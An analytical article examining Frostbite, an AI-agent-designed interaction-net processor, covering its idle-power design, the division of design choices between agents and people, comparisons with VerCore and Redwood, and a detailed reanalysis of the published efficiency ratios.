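Up to half of the tile time is idle, so the energy that an inactive tile uses matters. TechSpot writes that idle tiles "power down", PC Format writes that they can enter an inactive state, and ITBear writes that they enter an idle state to save power. None of these descriptions specifies whether the chip stops the tile's clock or disconnects its power supply.

Stopping a tile's clock keeps its circuits from switching, which saves most of the energy they use in normal operation. The tile's memories keep their contents and it can resume almost immediately, but its circuits leak current as long as the supply is on. Disconnecting the supply also stops nearly all of the leakage, but ordinary on-chip memory then loses its contents, and the circuits need time and energy to restart.

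Losing the contents would be a particular problem for Frostbite because a tile with no active pairs can still hold nodes that are waiting for a partner, like the second number in the unary addition. Cutting power to the whole tile would erase that part of the net. The chip would have to either move those nodes to an L3 node or another tile first, or cut power only to the rewriting circuits and let the memory continue to leak.

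A rough calculation shows how much the method could matter. ITBear reports that distributing the clock signal uses 41 percent of Frostbite's energy. The calculation assumes that this share applies to a busy tile and, purely for illustration, that leakage uses another 10 percent. It also assumes that a quad is running a program with no parallelism, so one tile is busy and three are idle throughout.

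| State of the three idle tiles | Extra energy, relative to the busy tile |
|---|---|
| Clock running, supply on | 153% |
| Clock stopped, supply on | 30% |
| Clock stopped, supply disconnected | Close to 0%, plus the cost of restarting |

Stopping the clock would provide most of the savings, and disconnecting the supply would still save a noticeable amount. This case matters for the published results because the company's test programs include long sequential chains. For five queens on a quad, where tiles are idle at most 20 percent of the time, leakage in idle tiles would add at most about 2.5 percent to the energy of the interactions. On sixteen tiles, leakage would add between 3 and 12 percent.

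The chip also needs a way to wake an inactive tile. The tile could check its neighbours for work at intervals, but each check uses energy, and the start could be delayed by up to one interval. Alternatively, a busy neighbour could send a wake-up signal when its list grows, but a small circuit in the inactive tile would have to stay on. If a restart took hundreds of cycles, disconnecting a tile's power during short pauses would be wasteful, and a program such as five queens may have many short pauses.

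### Frostbite and an in-order core compared

The right-hand column below describes dual-issue in-order cores in general, since Architect Labs has not named the reference core.

| Feature | Frostbite | Dual-issue in-order core |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduling | Each tile rewrites its own active pairs, then takes work from its neighbours | The core starts up to two instructions per cycle in program order and stalls when the next one is not ready |
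| Dependencies | The wires of the net show them explicitly | The core compares the registers that nearby instructions use |
| Memory | Each tile has a small memory, the quad adds four L3 nodes, and every value has one owner | Registers and caches hold data from main memory, and any code may change any variable |
| Parallelism | Any number of active pairs can run at once, up to the number of tiles, without threads | Two instructions can start together, and further parallelism requires more cores and usually threads |
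| Software compatibility | Programs need to be in Vine, compiled for a new instruction set | Existing programs run if they were compiled for the core's instruction set |

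## Which design choices the AI agents made and which people made

AI agents worked on every level of Frostbite, but people made several decisions before the agents started, and interaction nets are decades older than the company. This division matters for interpreting the efficiency figures because an advantage that comes from interaction nets in general should extend to other chips built on them, while one that comes from the agents' tuning may depend on the programs they tuned with.

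### From a set of programs to a first proposal

The project began with a choice of 25 programs, all picked by people, according to TechSpot. Architect Labs sorted them by how their work is structured: many independent pieces at once, rounds of parallel work, long sequential chains, branches that depend on the data, and recursion, in which a function calls itself. Each category had some programs in the search set, which the agents could use for tuning, and others in the held-out set. The code for some programs follows the SPLASH-2 benchmark suite at one sixty-fourth of the original size, because the company considered the full versions unsuitable for exploratory work.

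The agents read research papers and existing benchmarks, then wrote simple Python models to compare possible designs. Such a model might count the steps a program takes and the data it moves, without describing any circuits. Based on these comparisons, the agents chose the concept of a processor for interaction nets.

The reports do not list the rejected alternatives. An obvious candidate would have been a dataflow processor, which starts each operation as soon as its inputs arrive and therefore also makes dependencies explicit. Without the list, it is hard to tell whether interaction nets were clearly better or several designs would have done about as well.

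The agents described the concept in a 141-page document covering the programming model, the runtime system, and the main blocks of the chip. The team deleted the document once the agents had generated the first RTL. Architect Labs writes that many of the document's numbers were well off, and TechSpot calls them physically impossible. Deleting it probably also helped because agents that read an outdated specification may design to its figures.

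### Testing 58 ideas

Swarms of agents, many working in parallel, then proposed changes and tested each one on a fast software model of the whole chip. They worked in separate copies of the project's files, called worktrees, so they could experiment without disturbing one another. Faisal reports that the company considered 58 design ideas and kept 37, or 64 percent. The reports do not define an "idea" or state whether agents or staff made the final decision on each.

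A fast model lets agents try many changes, but it can miss physical effects. For example, a change might cut the number of cycles a program needs by 10 percent but add logic that makes each cycle 15 percent longer. The program would then take 3.5 percent more time, but a model that counts only cycles would show an improvement. The agents carried the design through to layout, where such errors become visible, but the reports do not state how many of the 37 ideas they re-tested at that stage.

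The choice of programs also affected which ideas the agents kept. For example, an improvement in handling large data would show no benefit on programs whose data fits in the tiles' own memories, so the agents would have had no reason to keep it.

The company's project timeline ends with ablations, experiments that remove one feature at a time to measure its contribution. Their results would be the most direct evidence of which ideas produce the advantage, but the reports do not include them.

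### ASL, Arcmodel and formal proof

English is too ambiguous to tell many agents exactly what a chip should do. The sentence "an idle tile takes work from a neighbour" doesn't specify how much work the tile takes, or what happens if two idle tiles try to take work from the same neighbour in the same cycle. Two agents could build the two sides of that exchange on different assumptions, and the two sides might not work together even if each works by itself.

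Faisal says that to avoid this, the team built its own specification language, ASL, and used it to write Arcmodel, a model of the whole system. This fits what Hussain told SiliconANGLE in June, that designing chips with AI requires rethinking the entire process instead of forcing agents into existing workflows. Arcmodel is probably the fast model on which the swarms tested their changes, although the reports do not explicitly connect the two.

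Faisal credits both ASL and Arcmodel to "the team", so people may have written part of Arcmodel. If so, they may deserve more of the credit for the design, because a complete system model contains much of the architecture.

A precise specification also makes formal proof possible. An ordinary test checks a circuit on chosen inputs, while a formal proof shows that a property holds for every input. A circuit that adds two 32-bit numbers has 2⁶⁴ possible pairs of inputs, and testing them all at a billion pairs per second would take about 585 years. Proof software turns the circuit and the property into logical formulas and shows that no input can violate the property. On Frostbite, a useful property to prove would be that no connection is ever lost when two tiles change the same wire at the same moment. Tests could easily miss a lost connection of this kind because it depends on exact timing.

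Architect Labs says its AI systems verified Frostbite from end to end, but the reports do not list the properties the systems proved. *Redwood* (2026), the company's paper on its earlier accelerator, reports that the system generated both formal proofs and conventional test environments for that chip. Every block reached 95 percent coverage through commercial tools, the company's own proof engine and tests on hardware. Coverage measures how much of a design the checks have exercised, not the probability that the design is correct.

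A proof can show that a circuit matches its specification, but if the specification, Arcmodel, contained an error, the agents could have built a matching circuit with the same error. Vine offers an independent check, because the IVM already runs Vine programs on ordinary computers and should give the same results as Frostbite. It is unclear from the reports whether the company made this comparison. Proofs of correctness also do not verify the power figures.

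### Where each choice came from

The table separates the origin of each idea from the decision to use it in Frostbite, because the agents chose several ideas they did not invent.

| Choice | Origin of the idea | Who chose it for Frostbite |
|---|---|---|
| Interaction nets | Lafont, 1990 | Agents |
| Vine as the programming language | Tendrils Compute | Not given |
| Programs, their sizes and the held-out set | Existing algorithms and benchmarks | People |
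| ASL as the specification language | Architect Labs | People |
| Instruction set and circuits | New, with standard parts such as arithmetic units | Agents |
| Work stealing between neighbouring tiles | Software schedulers | Agents, without a request |
| Inactive state for tiles without work | Standard power-saving methods | Agents, without a request |

Work stealing is the clearest reported case of the agents adding something on their own. TechSpot writes that nobody had asked for it or for the inactive state. But programmers have used work stealing in software for decades, and the agents could have learned of it from the papers they read or from their language models' training. The IVM also redistributes work, although through a central thread. The agents made a substantial design decision when they adapted this known method by building it into hardware, letting each tile exchange work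 directly with its neighbours, and combining it with an inactive state.

Architect Labs says it was surprised to find other novel hardware and runtime features that would have been difficult to design otherwise. The reports describe only work stealing and idling, so outsiders cannot yet judge how original the rest are.

### "Zero architectural priors"

The company says it designed Frostbite with "zero architectural priors". The reports support this if it means that nobody gave the agents a design to start from. The agents received no instruction set or pipeline to implement, and TechSpot writes that they had no existing design to build on.

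The agents read the research literature, which already contained interaction nets and arguments for running them on dedicated hardware, so the phrase is misleading if it means that they started without any assumptions about what a processor should be like. Vine had been public since at least 2025. Tendrils had also chosen interaction nets for its processor. Its funding announcement came too late to have inspired Frostbite, but it shows that people were already pursuing the idea.

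The way people sorted the programs may also have influenced the agents' choice of concept. Sorting them by how they expose their work draws attention to dependencies and parallelism, which an interaction net makes explicit. If people had sorted them by memory use, with one category for scanning large arrays and another for looking up items in huge tables, the agents might have concentrated on the memory system and chosen a different concept. But one of the five categories was long sequential chains, which gain little from extra tiles, so people did not simply pick programs that suit interaction nets.

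The goal was also a reason to try an unfamiliar design. Architect Labs wanted to know whether its systems could discover hardware that radically outperforms human designs. A conventional core with 10 percent better efficiency would have been useful but would not have met that goal.

Repeating the exploration several times with different sets of programs would be a good test of how much the concept depends on people's choices. If the agents kept arriving at interaction nets, the concept would depend less on those choices. The reports do not mention any repeated runs.

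Comparing Frostbite with the Tendrils processor could eventually help show how much of Frostbite's advantage comes from interaction nets and how much from the agents' tuning. If both chips showed a similar advantage over the same conventional core, interaction nets, which both use, would be the more likely explanation. But Nexithon Technologies points out that Tendrils has no announced benchmarks or date for sending a design to a factory.

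### Redwood and VerCore

Two other AI-built designs from 2026, including Redwood, left less to the agents. Two human architects wrote Redwood's high-level specification. The AI system then generated everything below it, including the RTL, the proofs and the low-level software, in under two weeks without human intervention. When the specification changed, the system could verify the new version and load it onto the hardware in under 48 hours. In its Frostbite post, Architect Labs describes Redwood as starting from a given architecture.

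The startup Verkor gave its agent system still tighter instructions for a processor called VerCore. According to *Design Conductor* (Krishna, Krishna and Chin, 2026), the system went from a 219-word brief to a finished layout in 12 hours. The brief required the existing RISC-V instruction set and a five-stage pipeline, "in-order, single-issue of course". It also specified how to build the registers, allowed at most 1.5 clock cycles per instruction and set a target clock speed of 1.6 GHz. The finished core reached 1.48 GHz in a 7-nanometre process model and occupied about 0.003 square millimetres, excluding caches. A Frostbite quad is more than 280 times as large, but its area includes its memories.

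The agent still made real design decisions, such as where in the pipeline to work out the result of a branch. Doing this a stage earlier wastes one cycle instead of two when the program jumps elsewhere, but it puts more logic into one stage and can slow the clock. The agent took both versions through to layout and concluded that the one-cycle version was fast enough. Krishna and colleagues note that the agent essentially rediscovered a feature of the original five-stage MIPS processor. The agent also designed a four-stage multiplier that the brief had not described.

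The agent's mistakes show how much its instructions mattered. Without the limit on cycles per instruction, it sometimes produced a core that handled branches much worse. When given the limit, it added a cycle counter to its tests and checked its progress. It also once assumed that fewer dependent lines of code would make a faster circuit, and corrected this only after seeing timing reports from the design tools. Krishna and colleagues conclude that experienced human architects need to guide such systems. Frostbite's agents had no comparable description of a pipeline, so the search programs had to do more to distinguish good designs from bad ones.

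| | VerCore | Redwood | Frostbite |
|---|---|---|---|
| What people supplied | A brief that fixed the instruction set and pipeline | A high-level specification | Programs, a goal and a working method |
| Highest-level choice left to agents | Details within the pipeline | How to implement the specification | The model of computation |
| Design time | 12 hours | Under two weeks | Not given |
| Most advanced result | Layout | Working prototype on an FPGA | Layout |

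Familiar designs are also easier for agents to produce. Verkor reports in *Design Conductor 2.0* (2026) that some people in the industry raised this point about VerCore, since the models it used may have been trained on open RISC-V cores. The company then gave an improved version of its system the less standard task of designing VerTQ, an accelerator for an algorithm that compresses a language model's working memory. That project took about 80 hours, and Verkor credits the system with architectural judgement.

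The objection is weaker for Frostbite's circuits, because there are far fewer interaction-net processor designs to copy than RISC-V core designs. It is stronger for the choice of interaction nets, which the agents could find in published papers and in the documentation of a working language.

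## The measured advantages and what they imply

Architect Labs evaluated the finished design by comparing one Frostbite quad with one reference core on 25 small programs. The headline figure of 4.59 is an average of the 25 resulting ratios. Although the quad has four tiles, it is smaller than the reference core, at 0.792 square millimetres against 0.895.

### The 25 programs

Architect Labs lists the programs in five groups, by how each program exposes its work. Asterisks mark the five programs that the company added later.

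| Group | Search set (10) | Held-out set (15) |
|---|---|---|
| Parallel | Matrix multiplication, ChaCha20 encryption, sparse matrix times vector | 2D convolution, radix sort, principal component analysis* |
| Staged | Fast Fourier transform, "binomial" (probably option pricing) | Longest common subsequence, breadth-first search, "emeans" (probably k-means clustering), LU solve*, finite element analysis* |
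| Sequential | Biquad filter, SHA-256 hashing | Huffman coding, Kalman filter* |
| Branching | JSON parsing | Random forest, LZ4 decompression* |
| Recursive | Merge sort, n-queens | Quicksort, k-d tree, Fibonacci |

A 2D convolution slides a small grid of weights over an image. At each position, it multiplies the weights by the pixels underneath and adds up the products, and each position can be computed independently. In SHA-256, which computes a short fingerprint of a file, each round needs the output of the previous round, so the rounds have to run in order. The staged programs fall in between. For example, a breadth-first search of a network can examine all the points at the same distance from the start in parallel, but it has to finish them before moving on to the next distance.

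N-queens, the puzzle the company uses to illustrate the parallelism of nets, is in the search set, so the agents could tune the design for it. Three other programs are modelled on SPLASH-2 and shrunk by a factor of 64. Of these, the Fourier transform is in the search set, while radix sort and LU solve (which solves simultaneous equations) are held out.

The company describes the five programs it later added to the suite as more practical. They could be the best test in the suite, since the agents made at least some design decisions before anyone had picked these programs. That depends on whether staff chose them before seeing how Frostbite performed. The reports do not give the timing of that choice or a separate average for the five.

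### How the company obtained the figures

The two ratios depend on each machine's running time, power and area. Frostbite's figures all come from simulation, as Dosi notes in *Frostbite, la CPU progettata dall'AI promette 4,59x per watt* (2026). The quad's area is probably the most reliable of the three, since a layout fixes a circuit's size before manufacture.

Engineers usually estimate the power of an unbuilt chip by simulating its circuits running a program and counting how often each wire switches. They multiply each count by the energy one switch takes in the chosen manufacturing process, then add leakage. Architect Labs probably used a similar method, because its energy breakdown lists clock distribution separately, which a simple model of the architecture would be unlikely to provide. According to Faisal, the company says that checking its numbers against real silicon would take several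 rounds of manufacturing.

Much less is public about the reference core. The reports give its area, but not its clock speed, its manufacturing process or how much cache the area includes. The core exists in manufactured chips, so Architect Labs could have either measured its power or simulated it, but the reports do not specify which. They also do not state whether the company matched the two cores' clock speeds or processes.

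An unequal clock would distort performance per area much more than performance per watt.

### The results

Faisal and TechSpot report the same three averages for performance per watt. Individual results are available for only two programs, both from the held-out set.

| Programs | Performance per watt (reference core = 1) | Energy for the same work |
|---|---|---|
| All 25 | 4.59 | 22% |
| Search set (10) | 6.02 | 17% |
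| Held-out set (15) | 3.83 | 26% |
| 2D convolution | 23.12 | 4% |
| Fibonacci | 1.15 | 87% |

For performance per area there is a single figure, 8.77, with no split between the two sets.

The held-out average of 3.83 is a better guide than the 4.59 to how Frostbite would do on a new program of similar size, because the 4.59 includes ten programs that the agents used to decide which changes to keep. Downing reports the 3.83 directly under the headline.

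The energy ratio for convolution is surprisingly high at 23.12, which means that Frostbite does the whole convolution, arithmetic included, on 4.3 percent of the reference core's energy. Removing all the overhead from the video-encoding chip that Hameed and colleagues analysed would have gained only a factor of 20. Either arithmetic takes a smaller share of the energy in the reference core than it did in that older chip, or the two machines do different amounts of arithmetic for the same convolution. Both are possible. A compiler can easily leave a conventional core with extra additions to compute each pixel's address.

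The energy saving on Fibonacci was only 13 percent, which is surprisingly small if Architect Labs used the usual recursive program. That program finds each Fibonacci number by separately computing the two before it. Neither computation depends on the other, so the program's net would have plenty of active pairs to spread over four tiles.

### What the geometric mean does to the numbers

The averages are geometric means. To find the geometric mean of 25 ratios, one multiplies them all together and takes the 25th root.

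The geometric mean is the standard way to average ratios because it does not matter which machine is in the numerator. Suppose machine A is four times as efficient as machine B on one program and a quarter as efficient on another. The ordinary average of 4 and 0.25 is 2.125, which makes A look about twice as efficient. Dividing B's efficiency by A's instead gives 0.25 and 4, so the average is the same and B looks about twice as efficient. The geometric mean is 1 in both cases.

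The three published averages are consistent with one another:

- The ten search programs multiply to 6.02¹⁰, or about 62.5 million.
- The fifteen held-out programs multiply to 3.83¹⁵, or about 560 million.
- The product of the two is about 3.5 × 10¹⁶, and its 25th root is 4.59.

An ordinary average weighted 10 to 15 would have given 4.71.

Convolution alone raises the held-out average from about 3.4 to 3.83. By the same method, dividing 560 million by convolution's 23.12 leaves about 24.2 million for the other fourteen held-out programs, and the 14th root of that is 3.37. Without convolution, the average for the whole suite would be 4.29. Leaving out Fibonacci instead would raise the held-out average to 4.17, and leaving out both would give 3.66. On the held-out programs, Frostbite is typically about three and a half to four times as efficient, with a very wide spread.

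A geometric mean also differs from the reduction in total energy. Suppose a reference core uses one joule on convolution and one on Fibonacci. Frostbite would use 0.04 joules on the first and 0.87 on the second, for a total of 0.91, which is an overall improvement by a factor of 2.2. The geometric mean of the two ratios is 5.2. The total improves less because the programs that gain least account for most of the remaining energy. A device that spent equal energy on all 25 programs would therefore improve by a factor of less than 4.59, though the exact factor depends on 23 ratios that the reports don't give.

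### The gap between the two sets

The search-set average is 57 percent higher than the held-out average. Tuning is the obvious explanation, since the agents kept changes that helped the search programs, but some of the gap may come from differences between the programs in the two sets.

The mix of program groups can explain only a little of the gap between the search and held-out averages. Parallel programs make up 30 percent of the search set and 20 percent of the held-out set. If their ratios were three times as high as those of the other programs, this difference would raise the search average by about 12 percent relative to the held-out average (3 to the power of 0.1). Staged programs make up 20 percent of the search set and 33 percent of the held-out set, which could add somewhat more to the gap if they do badly on Frostbite.

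Chance is harder to rule out. The convolution and Fibonacci results alone imply that a typical held-out program differs from the average by a factor of at least 1.8. If the search programs vary that much too, a random division of the 25 programs would produce a gap this large around 7 percent of the time, or more often if the true spread is wider. So tuning probably inflated the search-set result, but two averages are not enough to determine by how much. The individual ratios would help, as would results from an early version of the design, which would show whether the gap grew as the agents worked.

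### From the ratios to speed and power

The reports do not give Frostbite's speed or power relative to the reference core, but the two headline ratios and the two areas are enough to infer both. This assumes that both ratios cover the same 25 programs and that Architect Labs calculated 8.77 from the published areas.

Multiplying the performance-per-area ratio by the relative area of the quad gives its relative speed:

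8.77 × 0.792 / 0.895 = 7.76

Dividing this speed by the performance-per-watt ratio gives the relative power:

7.76 / 4.59 = 1.69

These steps work for a single program and for averages over several programs, provided both averages are geometric means. Dividing one geometric mean by another gives the geometric mean of the individual ratios, but arithmetic means don't have this property.

| Inferred quantity | One quad (reference core = 1) | One tile's share |
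|---|---|---|
| Area | 0.88 | 0.22 |
| Speed | 7.76 | 1.94 |
| Power while running | 1.69 | 0.42 |
| Power per unit of area | 1.91 | 1.91 |

On these numbers, a Frostbite quad would draw about 70 percent more power than the reference core but use less energy, because it would finish in about an eighth of the time. Ignoring leakage, the quad would draw the same power as the reference core if its clock were slowed to about 59 percent of full speed, and it would still be 4.59 times as fast.

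The power per unit of area follows from the two ratios (8.77 / 4.59), so it does not depend on the published areas. It would matter most in the full grid of sixteen tiles. If all four quads were as busy as the one in the test, they would draw 6.8 times the power of a reference core, and the chip would have to shed that power as heat from about three square millimetres.

The conclusion that power goes up holds for a fairly wide range of areas. If the company left parts of the quad, such as the L3 nodes, out of the area it used to calculate 8.77, the speed and power would both be lower. But for the quad to draw no more power than the reference core, that area would have to be 0.47 square millimetres or less, about 59 percent of the published figure.

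A different clock speed could change these advantages more. The reports do not specify which of Frostbite's two clock speeds the 8.77-fold advantage in performance per area is based on. If the company used the 800 MHz from synthesis, the advantage would fall to 5.48-fold for the finished layout, which runs at 500 MHz. The quad would then be about 4.9 times as fast as the reference core and draw about 6 percent more power, while its performance per watt would stay near 4.59 times the reference core's.

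### How fast a single tile would have to be

A quad is 7.76 times as fast as the reference core, which four-way parallelism alone cannot explain. Even if all four tiles were always busy, each would have to do nearly twice as much work as the reference core in the same time, with less than a quarter of the core's area.

Real programs leave some tiles idle, which raises the speed required of each tile. Four tiles can run five queens between 3.2 and 4 times as fast as one. If the average program in the suite sped up as much, one tile would have to be 1.9 to 2.4 times as fast as the reference core. If four tiles averaged only twice the speed of one, which is plausible for a suite with four programs in its sequential group, one tile would have to be 3.9 times as fast as the reference core.

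How much work this implies per clock cycle depends on the reference core's clock speed, which is unknown. The table is based on the assumptions that the quad runs at 500 MHz and that the reference core completes 0.94 instructions per cycle, the average that Fu and colleagues measured for their dual-issue core. The last column gives the number of conventional instructions that a tile's work would replace.

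| Assumed clock of the reference core | Cycles the reference core needs for each cycle of the quad | Instructions replaced per tile per cycle |
|---|---|---|
| 500 MHz | 7.8 | 1.8 |
| 1 GHz | 15.5 | 3.6 |
| 2 GHz | 31.0 | 7.3 |

Some interactions only join wires, so a tile that completed one interaction per cycle could hardly replace an average of seven conventional instructions per cycle, and even 1.8 would be impressive. If the inferred speed is right, the reference core's figures are therefore probably based on a clock not much faster than Frostbite's, or on a core that stalls more often than the one Fu and colleagues tested. Alternatively, Frostbite's tiles may do considerably more per cycle than rewrite one simple pair, for example by handling a whole group of nodes at once.

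## The case that the design produces the advantage

Architect Labs attributes Frostbite's efficiency to interaction nets, in which every step is local, every dependency is explicit and every value has exactly one owner. The company expects these properties to bring the main savings by letting the chip take parallelism straight from the program, without circuits to search for it, and keep data in small memories next to the circuits that use it. Work stealing should keep the tiles busy, and the inactive state should limit waste when there is too little work.

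The developer nilscrm, who is working full-time on another interaction-net processor, makes much the same case in an essay. The agreement lends the reasoning some support, but the reports include no measurement of any individual saving.

### The cost that each mechanism removes

An out-of-order core looks for parallel work among the instructions near the one it is running. In the comparison by Fu and colleagues, the out-of-order C910 could track at most 192 instructions. Two branches of a search may lie thousands of instructions apart in a sequential program, so such a core would never track both at once. In a net, the active pairs from both branches are ready as soon as earlier rewrites create them. Explicit dependencies therefore remove the need for circuits that look for parallel work, and they expose parallelism that those circuits could not have found.

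The design could also reduce the time spent waiting for inputs. nilscrm points out that all ready interactions are independent, so the hardware can safely fetch their inputs in advance. A tile could read the records of its next pair while it rewrites the current one. It would avoid the wasted fetches of a conventional core, which has to guess what it will need.

Earlier machines with explicit dependencies often lost their savings to other overheads. *OR-1 dataflow CPU sketch*, a design note, lists the problems of dataflow processors that match operations with their inputs at run time. The memory that does the matching may be far from the arithmetic, each execution unit may need its own copy of the instructions, and messages have to carry extra information. Interaction nets largely avoid the first problem. The inputs of a dataflow operation can arrive separately, so the machine has to find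 the one already waiting. In an interaction net, the wire from a node's principal port leads directly to its partner. The other two problems may remain in Frostbite, because any tile that expands a named net needs a description of it, and a node that moves to another tile has to carry its type and connections.

Single ownership removes coherence traffic on Frostbite because no other tile can have a copy of the data a tile owns. When one core of a conventional sixteen-core chip changes a shared variable, the hardware may have to invalidate copies in up to fifteen other caches. nilscrm argues that coherence rules technically make even an access to a core's nearest cache a global operation on a conventional chip. The saving should grow with the number of cores, so comparing a large Frostbite grid with a large multicore chip would show it best.

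Local rewriting reduces the energy needed for memory access. Stillwater's *Energy* explains that a sequential processor keeps its inputs, intermediate results and outputs in memory, and must send a request and wait for a reply to access them. Memory access takes a larger share of the energy the further the memory is from the arithmetic units. According to nilscrm, moving data already takes most of the energy in modern chips. A tile that holds both the nodes and the circuits that rewrite them would shorten the distance most of this data travels.

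A reader commenting on the Linux news site LWN (2025) doubted that interaction nets solve this problem. The comment was about Bend, a language that compiles to interaction nets and runs on graphics processors. Those chips need neighbouring threads to read neighbouring data, and the reader saw no reason for a net to be laid out that way. nilscrm agrees that conventional caches work poorly for nets. But the objection is weaker for dedicated hardware, as the reader partly conceded. In a small memory, reading a distant location takes about as much energy as reading the next one, so scattered nodes do little harm as long as the net fits.

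Work stealing removes idle time without a central scheduler. If the chip could not spread work, a program would stay on the tile where it started, and the quad would run five queens 3.2 to 4 times more slowly. Energy use would change much less, because the same interactions would still take place. Work stealing therefore matters far more for performance per area than for performance per watt.

The inactive state saves energy by putting idle tiles to sleep, but it does not make the program faster. In the earlier rough calculation for a program that keeps only one tile busy, stopping the clocks of the three idle tiles improves performance per watt by a factor of 1.9.

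### What the energy breakdown adds

ITBear reports three shares from the company's energy breakdown, and the remaining 27 percent covers everything else. The right-hand column below converts each share into a percentage of the energy the reference core would use for the same job. This conversion assumes that the breakdown is typical of the 25 programs, on which Frostbite uses an average of 21.8 percent of the reference core's energy.

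| Part of Frostbite | Share of Frostbite's energy | Relative to the reference core's total |
|---|---|---|
| Clock distribution | 41% | 8.9% |
| Network and scheduler | 26% | 5.7% |
| Fetching, decoding and issuing instructions | 6% | 1.3% |
| Everything else | 27% | 5.9% |

Instruction handling is the clearest saving, since a conventional core must fetch and decode every instruction it runs. But it cannot account for the whole advantage. If the reference core spends 40 percent of its energy on this work, cutting that to 1.3 percent would reduce total energy to 61.3 percent of its original level, an improvement by a factor of 1.6. Other savings would have to supply a further factor of 2.8.

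The figure in the last row is surprisingly small, given that it has to cover the arithmetic, the rewriting circuits and probably the memories. In the video-encoding chip that Hameed and colleagues analysed, the functional units alone took about 5 percent of the energy. If the reference core were similar, and Frostbite's arithmetic used as much energy, less than 1 percent would be left for reading and writing nodes. So probably either Frostbite's arithmetic units use less energy, or arithmetic takes a smaller share of the energy in the reference core. The company may also count some memory accesses under the network.

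Parallelism could save energy in clock distribution, the largest item. A clock signal switches in every cycle, so its energy depends on how much circuitry it reaches and how long the program runs. Hameed and colleagues saved no energy by adding cores, perhaps because each core brought its own clock wiring, caches and instruction handling. A Frostbite quad fits four tiles into slightly less area than one reference core. If the inferred speed is right, the quad also finishes in about an eighth of the time.

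The quad's clock would draw 69 percent as much power as the entire reference core (0.41 × 1.69), but for such a short time that it would use only 8.9 percent as much energy. If the reference core used 30 percent of its energy for its clock, clock energy per job would have fallen by a factor of 3.4.

The network and scheduler are mostly a new cost, which the other savings have to pay for as well.

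The reports do not give the results of the company's ablations. Even with those results, the value of interaction nets would be hard to isolate, because removing them would leave no working processor to test. Ablations can measure the effect of additions such as work stealing, but judging the underlying model requires comparing Frostbite with other machines.

### Which mechanisms help against an in-order core

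Architect Labs uses large multicore processors, naming Intel's Xeon, AMD's Zen and NVIDIA's Vera, to explain the overhead of caches and coherence. The reference core is a single in-order core, so it has little out-of-order or coherence hardware to remove. Two of the company's main arguments therefore explain very little of the measured advantage, although both could matter in a comparison with a larger chip.

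Four possible sources remain: parallelism within the same area, fewer stalls, more efficient memory access and less instruction handling. The first two mainly affect speed. The dual-issue core that Fu and colleagues tested could start two instructions per cycle but completed only 0.94 on average. If each of the quad's four tiles did the work of one instruction per cycle at the same clock speed, the quad would be 4.3 times as fast as that core. To reach the inferred advantage of 7.76, each tile would have to do the work of 1.8 instructions per cycle.

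Lower-energy memory access and less instruction handling reduce the energy used in each step, so they should contribute most to performance per watt. The ranking below is inferred, and the order of its first two rows is uncertain.

| Mechanism | Likely effect on performance per watt | Likely effect on performance per area |
|---|---|---|
| Cheaper memory access | Large, if the net fits in the local memories | Moderate |
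| Less instruction handling | Large | Moderate |
| Parallelism in the same area, with work stealing | Moderate, through lower clock energy and leakage per job | Large |
| Fewer stalls | Small to moderate, for the same reason | Moderate |
| Inactive state | Prevents a loss when tiles are idle | None |
| No coherence traffic | Close to none | Small |
| No out-of-order circuits | None | None |

The inactive state only prevents a loss, because the problem it solves comes from having four tiles. A single core has no other tiles to sit idle when a program lacks parallelism.

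The advantage of dedicated rewriting circuits over software does not belong in the table. HVM2, Victor Taelin's system for running interaction nets on conventional chips, reached 400 million interactions per second on one thread of an Apple M3 Max, or about ten cycles per interaction at a clock speed of about 4 GHz. A Frostbite tile of about 0.2 square millimetres would reach 500 million per second at 500 MHz if it completed one interaction per cycle.

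That would be impressive for a machine that has to run nets, but the reference core presumably ran ordinary compiled programs, so it never had to spend ten cycles emulating an interaction. nilscrm makes the same distinction, writing that custom hardware will clearly rewrite nets much faster but that the real question is whether it solves actual problems faster. nilscrm expects that in most areas it will not at first, because tens of thousands of engineers have spent decades improving conventional processors.

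### Convolution and Fibonacci

Published results cover two programs. Frostbite's performance per watt is 23.12 times the reference core's on 2D convolution but only 1.15 times on Fibonacci.

nilscrm's essay recommends interaction-net hardware for programs whose parallel work is irregular, such as route planning, sparse graph algorithms and some physical simulations, because graphics processors already handle regular work well. Convolution is highly regular because it repeats the same calculation at every pixel. A large gain over the reference core is still possible, since that core is not a graphics processor, but the gain probably has little to do with how well interaction nets handle irregular work.

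Four-way parallelism does not explain the advantage either. If the quad drew only as much power as the reference core, it would have to run the convolution 23 times as fast, or almost six times as fast per tile.

Counting the steps gives an idea of how efficient each one would have to be. The reports do not give the size of the grid of weights, but if it is three by three, each output pixel needs 9 multiplications and 8 additions. A simple loop on a conventional core might use 8 instructions per weight (two loads, a multiplication, an addition, two address updates, a comparison and a branch), or 72 per pixel.

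An interaction involves only two nodes, so adding two numbers takes at least two interactions, one for each number. Multiplying by a weight could take one if the compiler built the weight into the multiplying node. Each pixel contributes to nine results, so the net has to duplicate it eight times. The total is at least 33 interactions per pixel (9 for multiplying, 16 for adding and 8 for duplicating), not counting the work of finding the pixels.

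For Frostbite to be 23.12 times as efficient, an average interaction could then use at most about 9 percent of the energy of an average instruction. On the University of Pennsylvania's rough scale, that is slightly less than one read from random-access memory, but an ordinary interaction has to read two nodes and usually write something back. Small memories take less energy to read, so the figure is not impossible. A better-compiled loop on the reference core would lower the limit further.

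A more likely explanation is that Frostbite's tiles handle many nodes at once in regular code, for example by computing a whole sum of products in one step. CPUs and graphics processors do something similar. Stillwater notes that they have gained instructions that spread the overhead of instruction handling over more computation. If Frostbite groups nodes this way, much of the convolution result comes from a feature that interaction nets do not require and that the reports do not describe.

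Fibonacci also has plenty of parallelism, if the company used the usual recursive program. That program makes 21,891 calls to compute the 20th Fibonacci number, in chains at most 20 calls deep, so four tiles should rarely be idle. Since both programs could keep the quad busy, something other than parallelism must account for most of the twentyfold difference between their ratios.

Overhead per step is the best candidate. Each call does little arithmetic. Just over half of the calls only make a comparison and return, and the rest also do two subtractions and an addition. A call that continues uses its argument three times, so the net has to duplicate it twice. The net also has to resolve a branch and expand two nodes into new copies of the function's net. Each expansion writes a group of nodes that the tiles use up almost immediately. A conventional core has to save registers and a return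 address during a call, but it can keep these in its nearest cache. The program also has no large data that would benefit from local memories.

Poor sharing of work between the tiles could be another cause. HINet, a program hosted by McMaster University, runs interaction nets on conventional processors. According to its instructions, its Fibonacci example runs far less than four times as fast on four cores as on one, because HINet divides the work into extremely small pieces and does not group them. However, fine-grained nets can scale well. HVM2 reached 5,200 million interactions per second on 16 threads, 13 times its rate on one thread, although Taelin chose programs that were not sequential.

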